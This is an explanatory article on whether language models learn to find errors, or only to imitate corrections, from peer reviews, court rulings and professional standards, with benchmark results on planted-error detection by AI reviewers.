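# Do language models learn to correct errors from peer review, case law and professional standards, or only to imitate the results?

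## What is the difference between imitating corrections and learning to correct?

Science, the law and the professions all have ways of catching mistakes. Reviewers check papers before publication, higher courts review lower courts' decisions, and professional bodies rewrite rules that have failed. This work produces a great deal of text, including reviews, rulings and codes of practice. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text, including text of these kinds. They may learn the steps a careful reader takes to find an error, or only how the resulting corrections usually sound.

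Two models might review the same machine-learning paper and both write "the baselines are weak". Baselines are the existing methods that a paper compares its new method with, and beating old or weak ones proves little. The first model writes the sentence because reviews often contain it. The second writes it because it checked the comparisons and found that the strongest existing method was missing. Only the second model would have written something different if the paper had made better comparisons.

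Missing baselines are a realistic example because reviewers often complain about them. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, collected over 74,000 reviews from two years of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In a sample of 4,000 papers, weak or insufficient baselines were among the most common complaints about experiments. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review 300 ICLR papers. The models' reviews mentioned missing baseline comparisons more often than the human reviews did. The models may check comparisons more carefully than busy people do, or they may have learned a stock phrase, and counting complaints can't show which.

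A *product of error-correction* is a text that a correcting institution produces, such as a review, a ruling, a retraction notice or a rule. An *error-correction procedure* is the steps that find and repair a mistake, such as comparing a claim with its evidence and revising the claim when the two don't match.

### How three institutions correct errors

At ICLR, three to five reviewers typically read each submission. Each writes a summary, lists strengths, weaknesses and questions, and gives scores. The authors reply, sometimes with new experiments, and the reviewers can then revise their scores before the final decision. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, allows three rounds of this exchange. Kargaran and colleagues found that 81% of ICLR scores stayed the same in 2024 and 75% in 2025.

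The procedure behind a good peer review is harder to see than the review itself. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, describe one part of it. They treat a paper as a hierarchy in which a method produces results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support the announced findings. A finding is sound only if all the conclusions under it are sound and together support it, and the same goes for conclusions and their results. The reviewer has to check each link. Over-claiming, for instance, is a failure in the link between conclusions and findings, because the announced finding needs more conclusions than the paper has. Judging the method takes outside knowledge, but a reader can check most of the links above it from the paper alone.

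Courts correct errors through appeal. According to U.S. Courts, the American federal judiciary's website, appeals judges usually sit in panels of three and do not hear witnesses or take new evidence. The appealing party must show that a legal error affected the decision, and the judges generally overturn a finding of fact only if it was "clearly erroneous". Their ruling binds the lower courts in the same circuit.

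The Supreme Court can also overrule its own precedents. The National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* gives an estimate of 232 such cases between 1810 and 2020. Most justices want overruling to remain exceptional because correcting an old error disturbs law that people rely on. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent* describes this tension. The Court doesn't always state that it has overruled a decision. The Constitution Annotated's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) notes that readers must deduce some overrulings from the principles of related cases, and may disagree about them.

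In the professions, corrections often change the rule itself. After corporate failures raised questions about what auditors should have noticed, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2025) rewrote its standard on "going concern", the question of whether a company can stay in business. The revised standard requires auditors to evaluate management's own assessment even when they see no warning sign. They must examine its method, assumptions and data, look for bias, and cover at least twelve months from the approval of the accounts. The new rules apply to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Together with a revised standard on fraud, they also emphasize a questioning mindset and contradictory evidence. The going concern standard is an unusual result of correction because it describes a procedure, but a model can still recite it perfectly without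 ever carrying it out.

### How models learn from text

Developers train a language model in phases, the first and longest of which is *pretraining*. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that piece, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

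*Supervised fine-tuning* applies much the same penalty to a smaller set of chosen examples, such as papers paired with good reviews. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The practical difference, according to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), is that fine-tuning uses demonstrations from elsewhere, while reinforcement learning depends on the model's ability to find good attempts by itself.

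Recent work casts doubt on the idea that fine-tuning teaches imitation while reinforcement learning teaches procedures. Chu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, reported something close to this. They trained models on tasks whose rules they could vary, and fine-tuned models did badly once the rules changed, even when the training examples included errors and messages from a checker. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents the result as a clear answer. However, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the experiments behind this view differed a good deal in their conditions, and that Chu and colleagues had trained without long worked-out reasoning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave fine-tuning as large a budget of sampled solutions as reinforcement learning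 had, and it generalised as well as reinforcement learning did. When they also used a careful mixture of data sources, it generalised better.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to imitate, if imitation is rewarded. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) observe in *PaperCritic* that developers of AI reviewers have often rewarded similarity to a human's review or score, and call this "essentially a human review imitation problem". The name of the training method therefore doesn't show what a model has learned, so someone has to test the model.

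The basic tool is *out-of-distribution* testing, or testing on material that differs systematically from the training data, for example in subject, difficulty or kind of error. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) notes that models can reach superhuman scores on test questions drawn from the same source as their training data. Such scores are weak evidence of how a model will do on other material, and *Contextures* (2025) calls good performance on a new distribution extremely hard to achieve, in theory and in practice. The shift can be natural, as when a paper-reviewing model is given a legal contract, or artificial, as when an experimenter alters one number in a real paper. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classifies tests partly by this distinction.

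### Why agreement with human reviews is not enough

Suppose 100 papers each have one human review, and 60 of those reviews criticize the baselines. A model that criticizes the baselines of every paper would agree with the human reviews on this point 60% of the time without reading any of the papers.

Now suppose that the baselines really are weak in 50 of the papers. The human reviewers complain about 35 of the 50 weak papers and, mistakenly, about 25 of the 50 good ones. A second model checks the baselines and is always right. It agrees with the reviewers on the 35 weak papers they complained about and the 25 good ones they didn't, which also comes to 60.

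| | Complaints about the 50 weak papers | Complaints about the 50 good papers | Agreement with human reviews | Complaints after all weak baselines are repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always complains | 50 | 50 | 60% | 100 |
| Model that checks | 50 | 0 | 60% | 0 |

Agreement gives the two models the same mark. The last column separates them completely, and nobody needs a human review to fill it in.

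With the same numbers, pretraining may favour checking only weakly. A model that always puts the chance of a complaint at 60% has an average penalty of 0.97 bits per review. A model that checks can assign 70% to papers with weak baselines and 50% to those with good ones, which lowers the penalty to 0.94 bits. Checking helps predict what reviewers write only to the extent that they were responding to the paper, so the advantage would grow with more accurate reviewers.

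Real reviews are noisy too. Ryu and colleagues had a language model grade about 23,000 points from human and machine reviews of ICLR papers, and it judged that 45% of them did not rest on correct premises. Yet evaluations of AI reviewers often measure fluency or overlap with human reviews instead of whether the system finds the important problems, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) adds that scores for word overlap largely reward surface similarity.

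A better measure compares the points that reviewers raise. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, found that 39.23% of the comments by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, matched those of an individual ICLR reviewer, compared with 35.25% between two human reviewers. When the researchers shuffled GPT-4's reviews among the papers, the overlap fell to 3.91%, so GPT-4 was not simply giving every paper the same comments. It could still have been choosing stock criticisms by topic.

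The peer reviews that models are compared with are also changing, and agreement with "human" reviews may increasingly be agreement with other models. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured how much reviews of the same paper repeat each other. At ICLR, the overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027, and reviews that a detector flagged as machine-written overlapped more than the others.

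The same problem occurs outside reviewing. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) compares two models of an artificial language in which each string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. Both models got a perfect score on the 25 most frequent strings. One had learned the rule and would succeed at any length. The other, a neural network of a type that can represent the rule, got only a small fraction of string lengths right.

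### Five tests

Five kinds of test come closer to the procedure itself.

| Test | What a pass would show | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the soundness of the input | The output depends on whether the work holds up | The output follows other things, such as topic and wording |
| Plant a known error | The model can find this kind of error in someone else's text | The model lacks a procedure for this kind of error, or does not use it |
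| Look for the model's own errors | The checking works without a hint that something is wrong | Any checking of other people's text does not extend to the model's own |
| Move to another field | The skill does not rest on one field's stock complaints | The skill is local, or the model knows too little about the new field |
| Supply contrary evidence | The conclusion depends on the evidence | The conclusion stands whatever the evidence |

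The first test is modelled on one by Dycke and Gurevych, who made 391 altered copies of 133 accepted papers, each with one broken link in its reasoning. In one copy, a speech system that had beaten text-only baselines and earlier speech methods now "outperforms all existing models". Another 540 copies changed only the surface, such as the spelling, the layout or the use of the passive voice. These are the control, because a review may change when any words change. The test compares averages because a single review may reasonably leave out a flaw if the paper has worse problems. None of the automatic reviewers in the study reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to surface edits. The test can be passed, since an artificial reviewer that added a comment on each flaw and lowered its score did so.

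Planting an error lets researchers test more specifically whether a model can say what is wrong. *Tampered ML* (2026) takes experiment designs from published papers and inserts a realistic flaw, such as a leak of test data into the tuning of the model. Human judges compare the original and altered designs and decide whether the flaw is real and serious. In FLAWS, a test described in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), the model must rank where the error might be in each of 713 paper-error pairs. A reviewer that flags everything will catch every planted error, so false alarms on the clean version matter as much as hits. A model can also recognize an error from memory without checking the work. Dycke and Gurevych give the example of a mistake in a standard formula, which a model can spot because it has seen the correct version so often.

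A model that corrects a mistake in someone else's text may still leave the same mistake in its own, because the false belief that produced the error may still be there when the model rereads its answer. A model can also appear good at correcting itself simply by revising everything, so an experimenter has to count the right answers it spoils as well as the wrong ones it repairs.

PaperCritic is a useful early test of transfer to other fields. Ryu and colleagues trained a small model to assess the soundness of ICLR papers, then had it review computer code and legal contracts. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of its complaints that are good) with recall (the share of known problems it raises).

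| | Code review, F1 | Contract review, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.2 | 13.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.5 | 8.9 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 10.5 | 20.1 |

Something the model learned carried over to contracts, though it is not obvious that this was the ability to check them. Over the whole course of training, the model began raising many more of the known problems (recall rose from 15.0% to 37.3%), but its complaints were hardly more reliable (precision rose from 13.7% to 14.7%).

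A test of whether a model responds to contrary evidence also needs a control in which the evidence is worthless, because a model that gives way to every objection will change its mind in both cases. People are an uncertain standard for comparison. Kargaran and colleagues found that replies with evidence were associated with higher scores from ICLR reviewers, but the strongest predictors of a change were the reviewer's own first score and the other reviewers' scores.

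Few models will pass all five tests or fail all five. A model may learn a procedure that works only in some settings, which falls between pure imitation and a fully general procedure. *SoundnessBench* (2026) inserted severe mismatches of method into 100 research proposals that reviewers had considered sound. The model under test could detect them, so its judgments depended partly on method. It was still too lenient towards weak proposals with subtler, naturally occurring flaws.

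## How much of the correcting process survives in the written record?

A model can learn a checking procedure from text only if the text shows the procedure or contains enough clues to work it out. Finished research papers are a poor source for this. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the biologist Peter Medawar argued that papers misrepresent the thinking behind them, though not that scientists fake their results. A paper presents observations first and asks what they mean only at the end, as if the researcher had started with no expectations. Real research starts with a guess, which determines what is worth observing. If the guess leads to false predictions, the scientist drops or changes it. Readers rarely see this error correction because papers mostly report the guesses that survived.

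A quarter of a century earlier, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach had separated thinking as people perform it, the "context of discovery", from the form in which they communicate it, the "context of justification" (*Experience and Prediction*, 1938). His example was a mathematician's published proof, which differs from the way the mathematician reached it. He called the tidy version a "rational reconstruction" and thought it in some ways better than the original thinking. Most later philosophers have used his terms for the difference between conceiving a theory and testing it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*.

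Reviewers can do much of their checking on the finished paper, without knowing its history. So the paper gives a language model something to check, but few examples of a check that failed and what the researcher did next.

### Do machines need human false starts?

*Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes working on proofs for weeks and writing up only the last day's work. Its author imagines recording everything mathematicians say and write, especially the ideas that fail, but doubts that even this would be enough, because most breakthroughs happen in people's heads. One commenter recalls the mathematician Terence Tao calling for a database of failed attempts. Another objects that if people can explore dead ends in their heads, machines can explore their own and don't need to copy humans' failed attempts.

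The objection is strongest where checking is quick. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, either accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. A machine can therefore produce its own failures and learn from them. An attempt to make a new material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result, so records of past failures are more useful there. The paper cites a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. It concludes that a literature filtered for success cannot teach when to abandon a hypothesis. That conclusion is too strong for the written record as a whole, which also includes critical reviews and retractions.

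*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether records of failed attempts help AI agents, which are models that can run code and use other tools. The tasks were engineering problems that earlier agents had attempted thousands of times. One agent received a polished, paper-style account of the official solution, with its code, and another received a structured package that also included the earlier failed approaches. On 35 questions about those failures, accuracy was 15.7% with the polished account and 81.4% with the package. The gap is unsurprising, since the polished account didn't contain the answers.

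In another experiment, agents tried to beat the official solution on five tasks. The agent with the failure records made a useful start sooner on all five. On one task, it chose the key approach after 9 minutes, while the other agent took more than six hours. But the agent without the records finished ahead on two tasks, using moves that the records did not mention. With an older model, the agent with the records finished ahead on those two tasks. Five tasks are limited evidence, and the failures came from other AI agents, not people, but the results suggest that records of dead ends save time and can also narrow a capable model's search.

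### What each kind of document preserves

Finished papers are only one part of the record. A document used to learn error correction would ideally include the error, how someone detected it and the repair.

| Document | The error | How someone found it | The repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished paper | Usually missing | Usually missing | Present, but looks like the original plan |
| Open review file with author replies | Present as a reviewer's allegation | Often present in part | Present if the authors revise or run a new experiment |
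| Successive drafts or versions of code | Present, but unlabelled | Usually left to inference | Present |
| Opinion overruling a precedent | Usually explained | Present as the court's stated reasons | Present as a new rule |
| Retraction notice | Sometimes specific | Often only the name of an investigating body | Withdrawal, usually without a corrected result |
| Professional standard | Usually missing | Missing | Present as a rule |

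Even the corrected version of a paper is often incomplete. Liu and colleagues checked 23 machine-learning papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them, and the papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce 13 astrophysics papers from *Nature*, and 11 of the papers had at least one gap that left more than one way to proceed. These gaps matter to a model learning from the papers because each one leaves out a judgment that a checker would want to question.

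Open review files contain all three elements more often than papers do, but they often lack a reliable verdict. Most ICLR scores stay the same after the authors reply, and an unchanged score could mean that the reply failed or that the reviewer barely considered it. A model trained on these exchanges may learn how people argue about errors without learning who was right.

Retraction notices can leave out how the errors were found. In 2010, *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on vaccines and autism. Its short notice identified false claims about how the children had been referred and about ethical approval. The notice cited a panel of the General Medical Council, the British doctors' regulator, but did not describe the panel's investigation. Professional standards record even less about what went wrong. A reader has to turn to other documents to learn about the company failures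 that led to the revised rules on going concern.

Successive versions of a work show mistakes and repairs that the final version omits. Programmers save versions of their code with a tool called Git. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used these histories to recover 13,271 research decisions from 599 machine-learning projects. The projects' researchers later abandoned or replaced about 24% of those decisions. Gong and colleagues then gave a model the first one to three decisions of an unfamiliar project and asked it to predict the next. A second model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 for its similarity to what the project's researchers had done.

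| Guidance given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Lessons from finished papers | 1.33 |
| Lessons from project histories in shuffled order | 1.35 |
| Lessons from project histories in the true order | 1.62 |

Lessons from finished papers added almost nothing on average. Nearly all the benefit from the histories disappeared when the researchers scrambled the order of the decisions, so the order carried information missing from a list of things tried. However, the score measures resemblance to human choices, which may have been bad ones.

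More detailed records would not remove that problem. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, a 2026 essay, explains that a laboratory which considers five experiments and runs one learns the outcome of only that one. Its records can teach a model to imitate the laboratory's taste in experiments but can't show that the taste was good. If the records don't show whether an experiment failed because the hypothesis was wrong or because a chemical had spoiled, a model may also learn to abandon good ideas. The essay recommends recording the options, the expected results and the reasons for the choice before anyone knows the outcome, because people tidy their reasoning afterwards.

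### An overruling in detail

Courts have to give reasons, which makes their corrections easier to follow. In *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), the Supreme Court overruled a precedent that had stood for almost a century. Tompkins was walking beside a railway line in Pennsylvania when something projecting from a passing train struck him, and he sued the railroad in federal court. The railroad argued that under Pennsylvania's judge-made law he was a trespasser, to whom it owed very little duty of care.

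A 1789 statute required federal courts to follow "the laws of the several states". In *Swift v. Tyson* (1842), the Supreme Court read this as covering state statutes and local customs but not general judge-made law, so federal courts could ignore state judges' decisions on general questions of law.

Justice Louis Brandeis's opinion for the Court in *Erie* explains what was wrong with that reading. The legal historian Charles Warren had examined an original draft of the statute and concluded that its drafters meant to include judge-made law. Brandeis added that *Swift* was supposed to make the law more uniform, but state courts kept to their own views, so the outcome of a case could depend on which court heard it. He described a Kentucky taxi company that had re-formed itself in Tennessee to get into federal court, where it could enforce a contract that Kentucky's courts would have rejected.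 He also argued that the Constitution gave federal courts no power to make general law for the states. The Court therefore corrected the error by requiring federal courts to apply state law, including judge-made law, and told the lower court to reconsider the case on that basis.

Brandeis also wrote that the Court would not have abandoned such a widely used doctrine only because it had misread a statute. Few written corrections show how much evidence would not have been enough. A learner could take a fairly general procedure from the opinion: go back to the original source, look at the consequences of the existing rule, and weigh the seriousness of the error against the disruption of changing the rule.

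Some of the process is still missing from the record. The railroad had not asked the Court to overrule *Swift*, and Justice Pierce Butler complained in dissent that nobody had argued the constitutional question. The majority opinion is a rational reconstruction in Reichenbach's sense, written to justify the decision, and it doesn't explain what led the justices to reopen the question. Some historians have disputed Warren's reading of the draft, so a model could learn a sensible procedure from *Erie* along with a doubtful application of it.

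### Skills that people may never write down

Even a record of every draft and discussion might leave out some of the skill of correcting errors. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, argued that people know more than they can put into words, and called this tacit knowledge. Bisht and colleagues give the example of an experienced researcher who recognizes that a result looks too clean or that a curve has the wrong shape but cannot fully explain why.

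In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued more generally that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is true, and that skill does not consist of knowing rules. People can apply a rule well or badly. If applying it well required a second rule, applying the second well would require a third, and so on without end. A reviewer may know the rule "check that the baselines are strong" and still fail to recognize a weak baseline.

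Ryle's argument shows that no written rule contains the whole skill, but it leaves open whether the skill can be acquired from written examples, which is closer to what a language model does. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if some structure inside it causes it to behave in line with the rule, even if it can't state the rule. Davies's idea differs from Polanyi's, and experiments would have to establish whether a particular model has such a structure for checking papers.

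Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply the tacit-knowledge argument to language models. Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, sent some of them a professionally written paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists recognized it as fringe science and did not pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and considered attacks on relativity out of date. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn such judgments mainly by talking within small expert groups, where language models are absent. They accept that a model might happen to pick up similar criteria from the statistics of published text, but object that those statistics would also count against new ideas.

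But the physicists were deciding what deserved their attention, and none of those reasons identifies a mistake in the paper. Another of Collins and Thorne's examples is closer to finding an error. In the early days of one type of gas laser, scientists working from circuit diagrams naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser, which kept a connecting wire short. The field did not widely understand until later that a long wire had too much inductance (resistance to rapid changes in current), or describe the problem in those terms.

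A model trained after that point could read the explanation. Collins and Thorne reply that research always produces new unwritten knowledge, so the written record never catches up. This is a serious problem for peer review, because reviewers mostly judge new work.

### Can prediction recover the missing steps?

To predict text well, a model may have to reconstruct some of what the writer left out. If a paper gives two measurements and then their ratio, a model that can divide will predict the ratio better than one that has only learned which ratios are typical. Learning to predict text could likewise teach a model to compare a claim with its evidence, wherever that comparison affects what the writer says next.

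Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, produced early evidence about what models take from their training text. They studied two models from the company Cohere and estimated how much each of 5 million documents had influenced the models' answers. The basic formula is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is its prediction penalty on document x, f is the log-probability of the answer, and H is the curvature of the total training penalty. Giving the document slightly more weight in training would shift the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇L, and the formula estimates how much that shift would change the log-probability of the answer.

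The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For simple mathematical problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for these problems tended to demonstrate the method instead. Text or code showing how to calculate the slope of a line ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others.

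This is good evidence that the models learned methods, at least in three easy kinds of mathematics and within a sample of the training data. It is weaker evidence that models recover unwritten steps by learning to predict text, because the influential documents often contained the steps. For error correction, the result suggests that models can learn more from sources such as *Erie*, which show how a method is applied, than from sources that give only a verdict. Models may also learn methods from data that humans did not write. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that early training on abstract data generated by algorithms improves a model's later learning from language, code and mathematics.

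In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), Ruan, Band and colleagues tried to recover the unwritten steps. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write out the background knowledge and reasoning that seemed to be missing between passages of mathematical web pages. They then trained a small model on the pages together with these "latent thoughts" and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems.

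| Training text | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% |
| About 17 times as much original text | 11.2% |
| Pages rewritten by GPT-4o-mini to include reasoning | 19.4% |
| Original pages with latent thoughts | 25.4% |

Some of the gain must have come from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge, since its rewritten pages also helped a great deal. In a further experiment, the small model started from a limited set of GPT-4o-mini's examples, then wrote its own latent thoughts and improved for at least three rounds. It sampled four candidate thoughts for each passage and favoured those that were simple and made the passage more probable. So a model can recover useful reasoning from finished text, although the small model gained much less from ordinary prediction on the same pages.

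The recovered reasoning need not match the author's. A tidy derivation can make a passage probable even if the author made mistakes along the way, and the thoughts GPT-4o-mini generated were consistently tidy. Such rational reconstructions, to use Reichenbach's term, may help a model check a derivation, but they give it little practice in noticing when one has gone wrong.

Recovering the idea behind a whole paper is harder. Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, gave seven leading models only the earlier literature a paper drew on and asked them to propose its central idea. Across 643 papers in six scientific fields, individual models succeeded 3.4% to 15.0% of the time. When models reviewed one another's proposals and a tournament selected the best, the average success rate rose to 36.0%.

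## Do models find errors in papers or repeat what reviewers usually say?

Published reviews record reviewers' complaints more reliably than they record how reviewers checked the paper, so a model trained on them could learn to make complaints without learning to check. In recent studies with planted errors, models found from 1% to 81% of the errors. Much of that range comes from ordinary differences between models, instructions and errors. But two studies counted the errors found by models trained to imitate reviews, and in both, those models found the fewest or close to the fewest.

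### Breaking the reasoning without changing the style

Dycke and Gurevych used GPT-4o-mini to break the reasoning in the 133 papers in their study. The model mapped each paper's results, conclusions and findings as a graph, broke one link supporting the most important finding, and edited the text to match so that the altered paper still read smoothly.

Some edits changed the finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition. Others added an unsupported claim to the conclusion. One paper reported a 5% accuracy gain on a set of mathematics problems, and its altered copy added a 7% gain that no experiment had produced. A third kind changed a result but not the conclusion, for example by lowering a consistency score for ChatGPT from 0.907 to 0.807. Three researchers checked a sample of the altered papers and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness.

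With the copies that changed only the style, this made 931 altered versions. Twelve automatic reviewers assessed the originals and the altered versions, and Dycke and Gurevych measured three things about each review: how many aspects of the research logic it discussed, what share of its statements were positive, and what overall score it gave. A reviewer that notices broken reasoning should, on average, say more about soundness, praise less and give a lower score. To rank the reviewers, the researchers calculated

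z = |A − B| / s

Here A is the average change in the review after edits that break the paper's reasoning, B is the average change after style edits, and s is the standard deviation of the changes after style edits. They averaged z over the three measures.

| Reviewer | z |
|---|---|
| Artificial reviewer that always reports the flaw | 1.702 |
| Reviewer2, fine-tuned on reviews | 0.126 |
| GPT-4.1 with a general prompt | 0.078 |
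| DeepReviewer, fine-tuned on reviews and synthetic reasoning | 0.042 |

Reviewer2's lead over the other real systems means little, because none of the twelve real systems showed a statistically significant difference on any of the three measures. The artificial reviewer confirmed that the test can detect an effect. For each altered version of a paper, it paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original and responded to the flaw only if the version contained one.

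However, the artificial reviewer was much more consistent than the real systems. After a style edit, its new review shared 96% of its points with the old one, compared with 27% to 57% for the real systems. With that much variation, the experiment could easily fail to detect that a real system catches one flaw in five. It therefore rules out a strong response to broken reasoning but not a weak one. It also used models available in mid-2025 or earlier.

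### What training on reviews adds

Counting the errors that each review mentions is a more sensitive test. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) did this for 115 of the papers with broken reasoning. It compared four small systems, all built on the same model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained on the same collection of ICLR papers. It also tested three systems that gave instructions to a model about fifty times larger, without training it on reviews.

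| System | Errors found |
|---|---|
| CycleReviewer, small model fine-tuned on reviews | 2% |
| DeepReview, small model fine-tuned on reviews | 5% |
| ReviewRL, small model with reinforcement learning as well | 17% |
| ProReviewer, small model with reinforcement learning and a log | 27% |
| Three prompted systems using the large model | 15–21% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded reviews for being complete, engaging with technical detail, tying their criticisms to specific parts of the paper and giving a score close to the human average. Another model judged whether a review engaged with technical detail and tied its criticisms to the paper. The reinforcement learning did not use planted errors, but rewarding these general qualities seems to have improved error detection more than imitating reviews did.

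ProReviewer also keeps a log while it reads. It lists the paper's claims and marks each one as supported, weak or invalid as it finds evidence. Every criticism in its review must cite entries in the log. The designers supplied this error-correction procedure, and the small model learned to use it from the large model's examples and then through reinforcement learning. Its success therefore doesn't show that a model can work out such a procedure from human reviews. ProReviewer still missed 73% of the errors, including some that it had recorded in its log but left out of the review.

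The comparison did not include the untrained small model, so we can't tell whether imitating reviews damaged an ability the model already had or failed to add one. Damage is possible, since the small model that Ryu and colleagues trained became worse at reviewing code and contracts after supervised fine-tuning.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested a model with much more training on reviews. OpenReviewer-8B learned from about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 new papers, half of them astrophysics papers and half machine-learning papers. OpenReviewer found 1.1% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 1.7% of those in the machine-learning papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general model, found 60% to 81%, depending on the field and the instructions.

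GPT-5.5 is a far more powerful model, so we can't tell from the gap between them what training on reviews does. But OpenReviewer did hardly any better in machine learning, the field of the reviews it was trained on, than in other fields, so unfamiliar subjects don't explain its failure. It was also one of the two systems with the highest share of false criticisms on papers without planted errors. Its criticisms had little to do with whether a paper contained planted errors.

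Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, found a similar gap between resembling human reviewers and catching errors. Among several systems built on general models, AgentReview, which simulates the discussion between reviewers, authors and editors, produced the reviews closest in meaning to human ones but found only 6% of the contradictions that the researchers had planted. The researchers' own system produced less human-like reviews but found 28% with a single review. The two systems used different underlying models, which accounts for some of the difference, but a benchmark based on resemblance to human reviews would have ranked AgentReview higher even though it missed more contradictions.

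### Why the detection rates differ so much

Early results for general models were poor. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 papers with 91 real errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list. The second figure probably understates how often o3 was right because, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* points out, the test counts every unlisted criticism as false, even if it is correct. Later in 2025, GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors planted in the *FLAWS* papers when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper.

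By 2026 the best systems were finding most planted errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, and the weakest system, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Litvak also cites *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), in which the best system found 71.6% of errors across eight subjects.

These figures don't form a clean trend because the errors differed from study to study. But model strength clearly matters within a single study. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request to review astrophysics papers, and the models found 12%, 37% and 60% of the errors. Recent studies also don't always test recent models. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, which detected 12.1%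 of 145 planted errors.

Teo and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model's strength from the effect of the reviewing system's design. They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 conference papers. Their system reads each paper three times, first to make an outline, then to take detailed critical notes, and finally to write the review.

| System | Contradictions found |
|---|---|
| Simple reviewer using a GPT model and a shortened paper | 6.4% |
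| Simple reviewer using Claude Sonnet 4 and the uncut text | 16.4% |
| Three-reading system using Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% |

The researchers attribute the first improvement to the change of model, but the simple reviewer with the GPT model received only a shortened version of each paper, while the one with Claude received the full text. Some of the gain must come from the passages that the GPT reviewer never received. The second improvement is better evidence that a reading procedure helps, since both systems used the same model.

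Instructions can matter as much as the model. When Alharbi added an instruction to check the paper's claims against its results, tables and figures, detection rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of checking instructions.

| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long instructions |
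|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |

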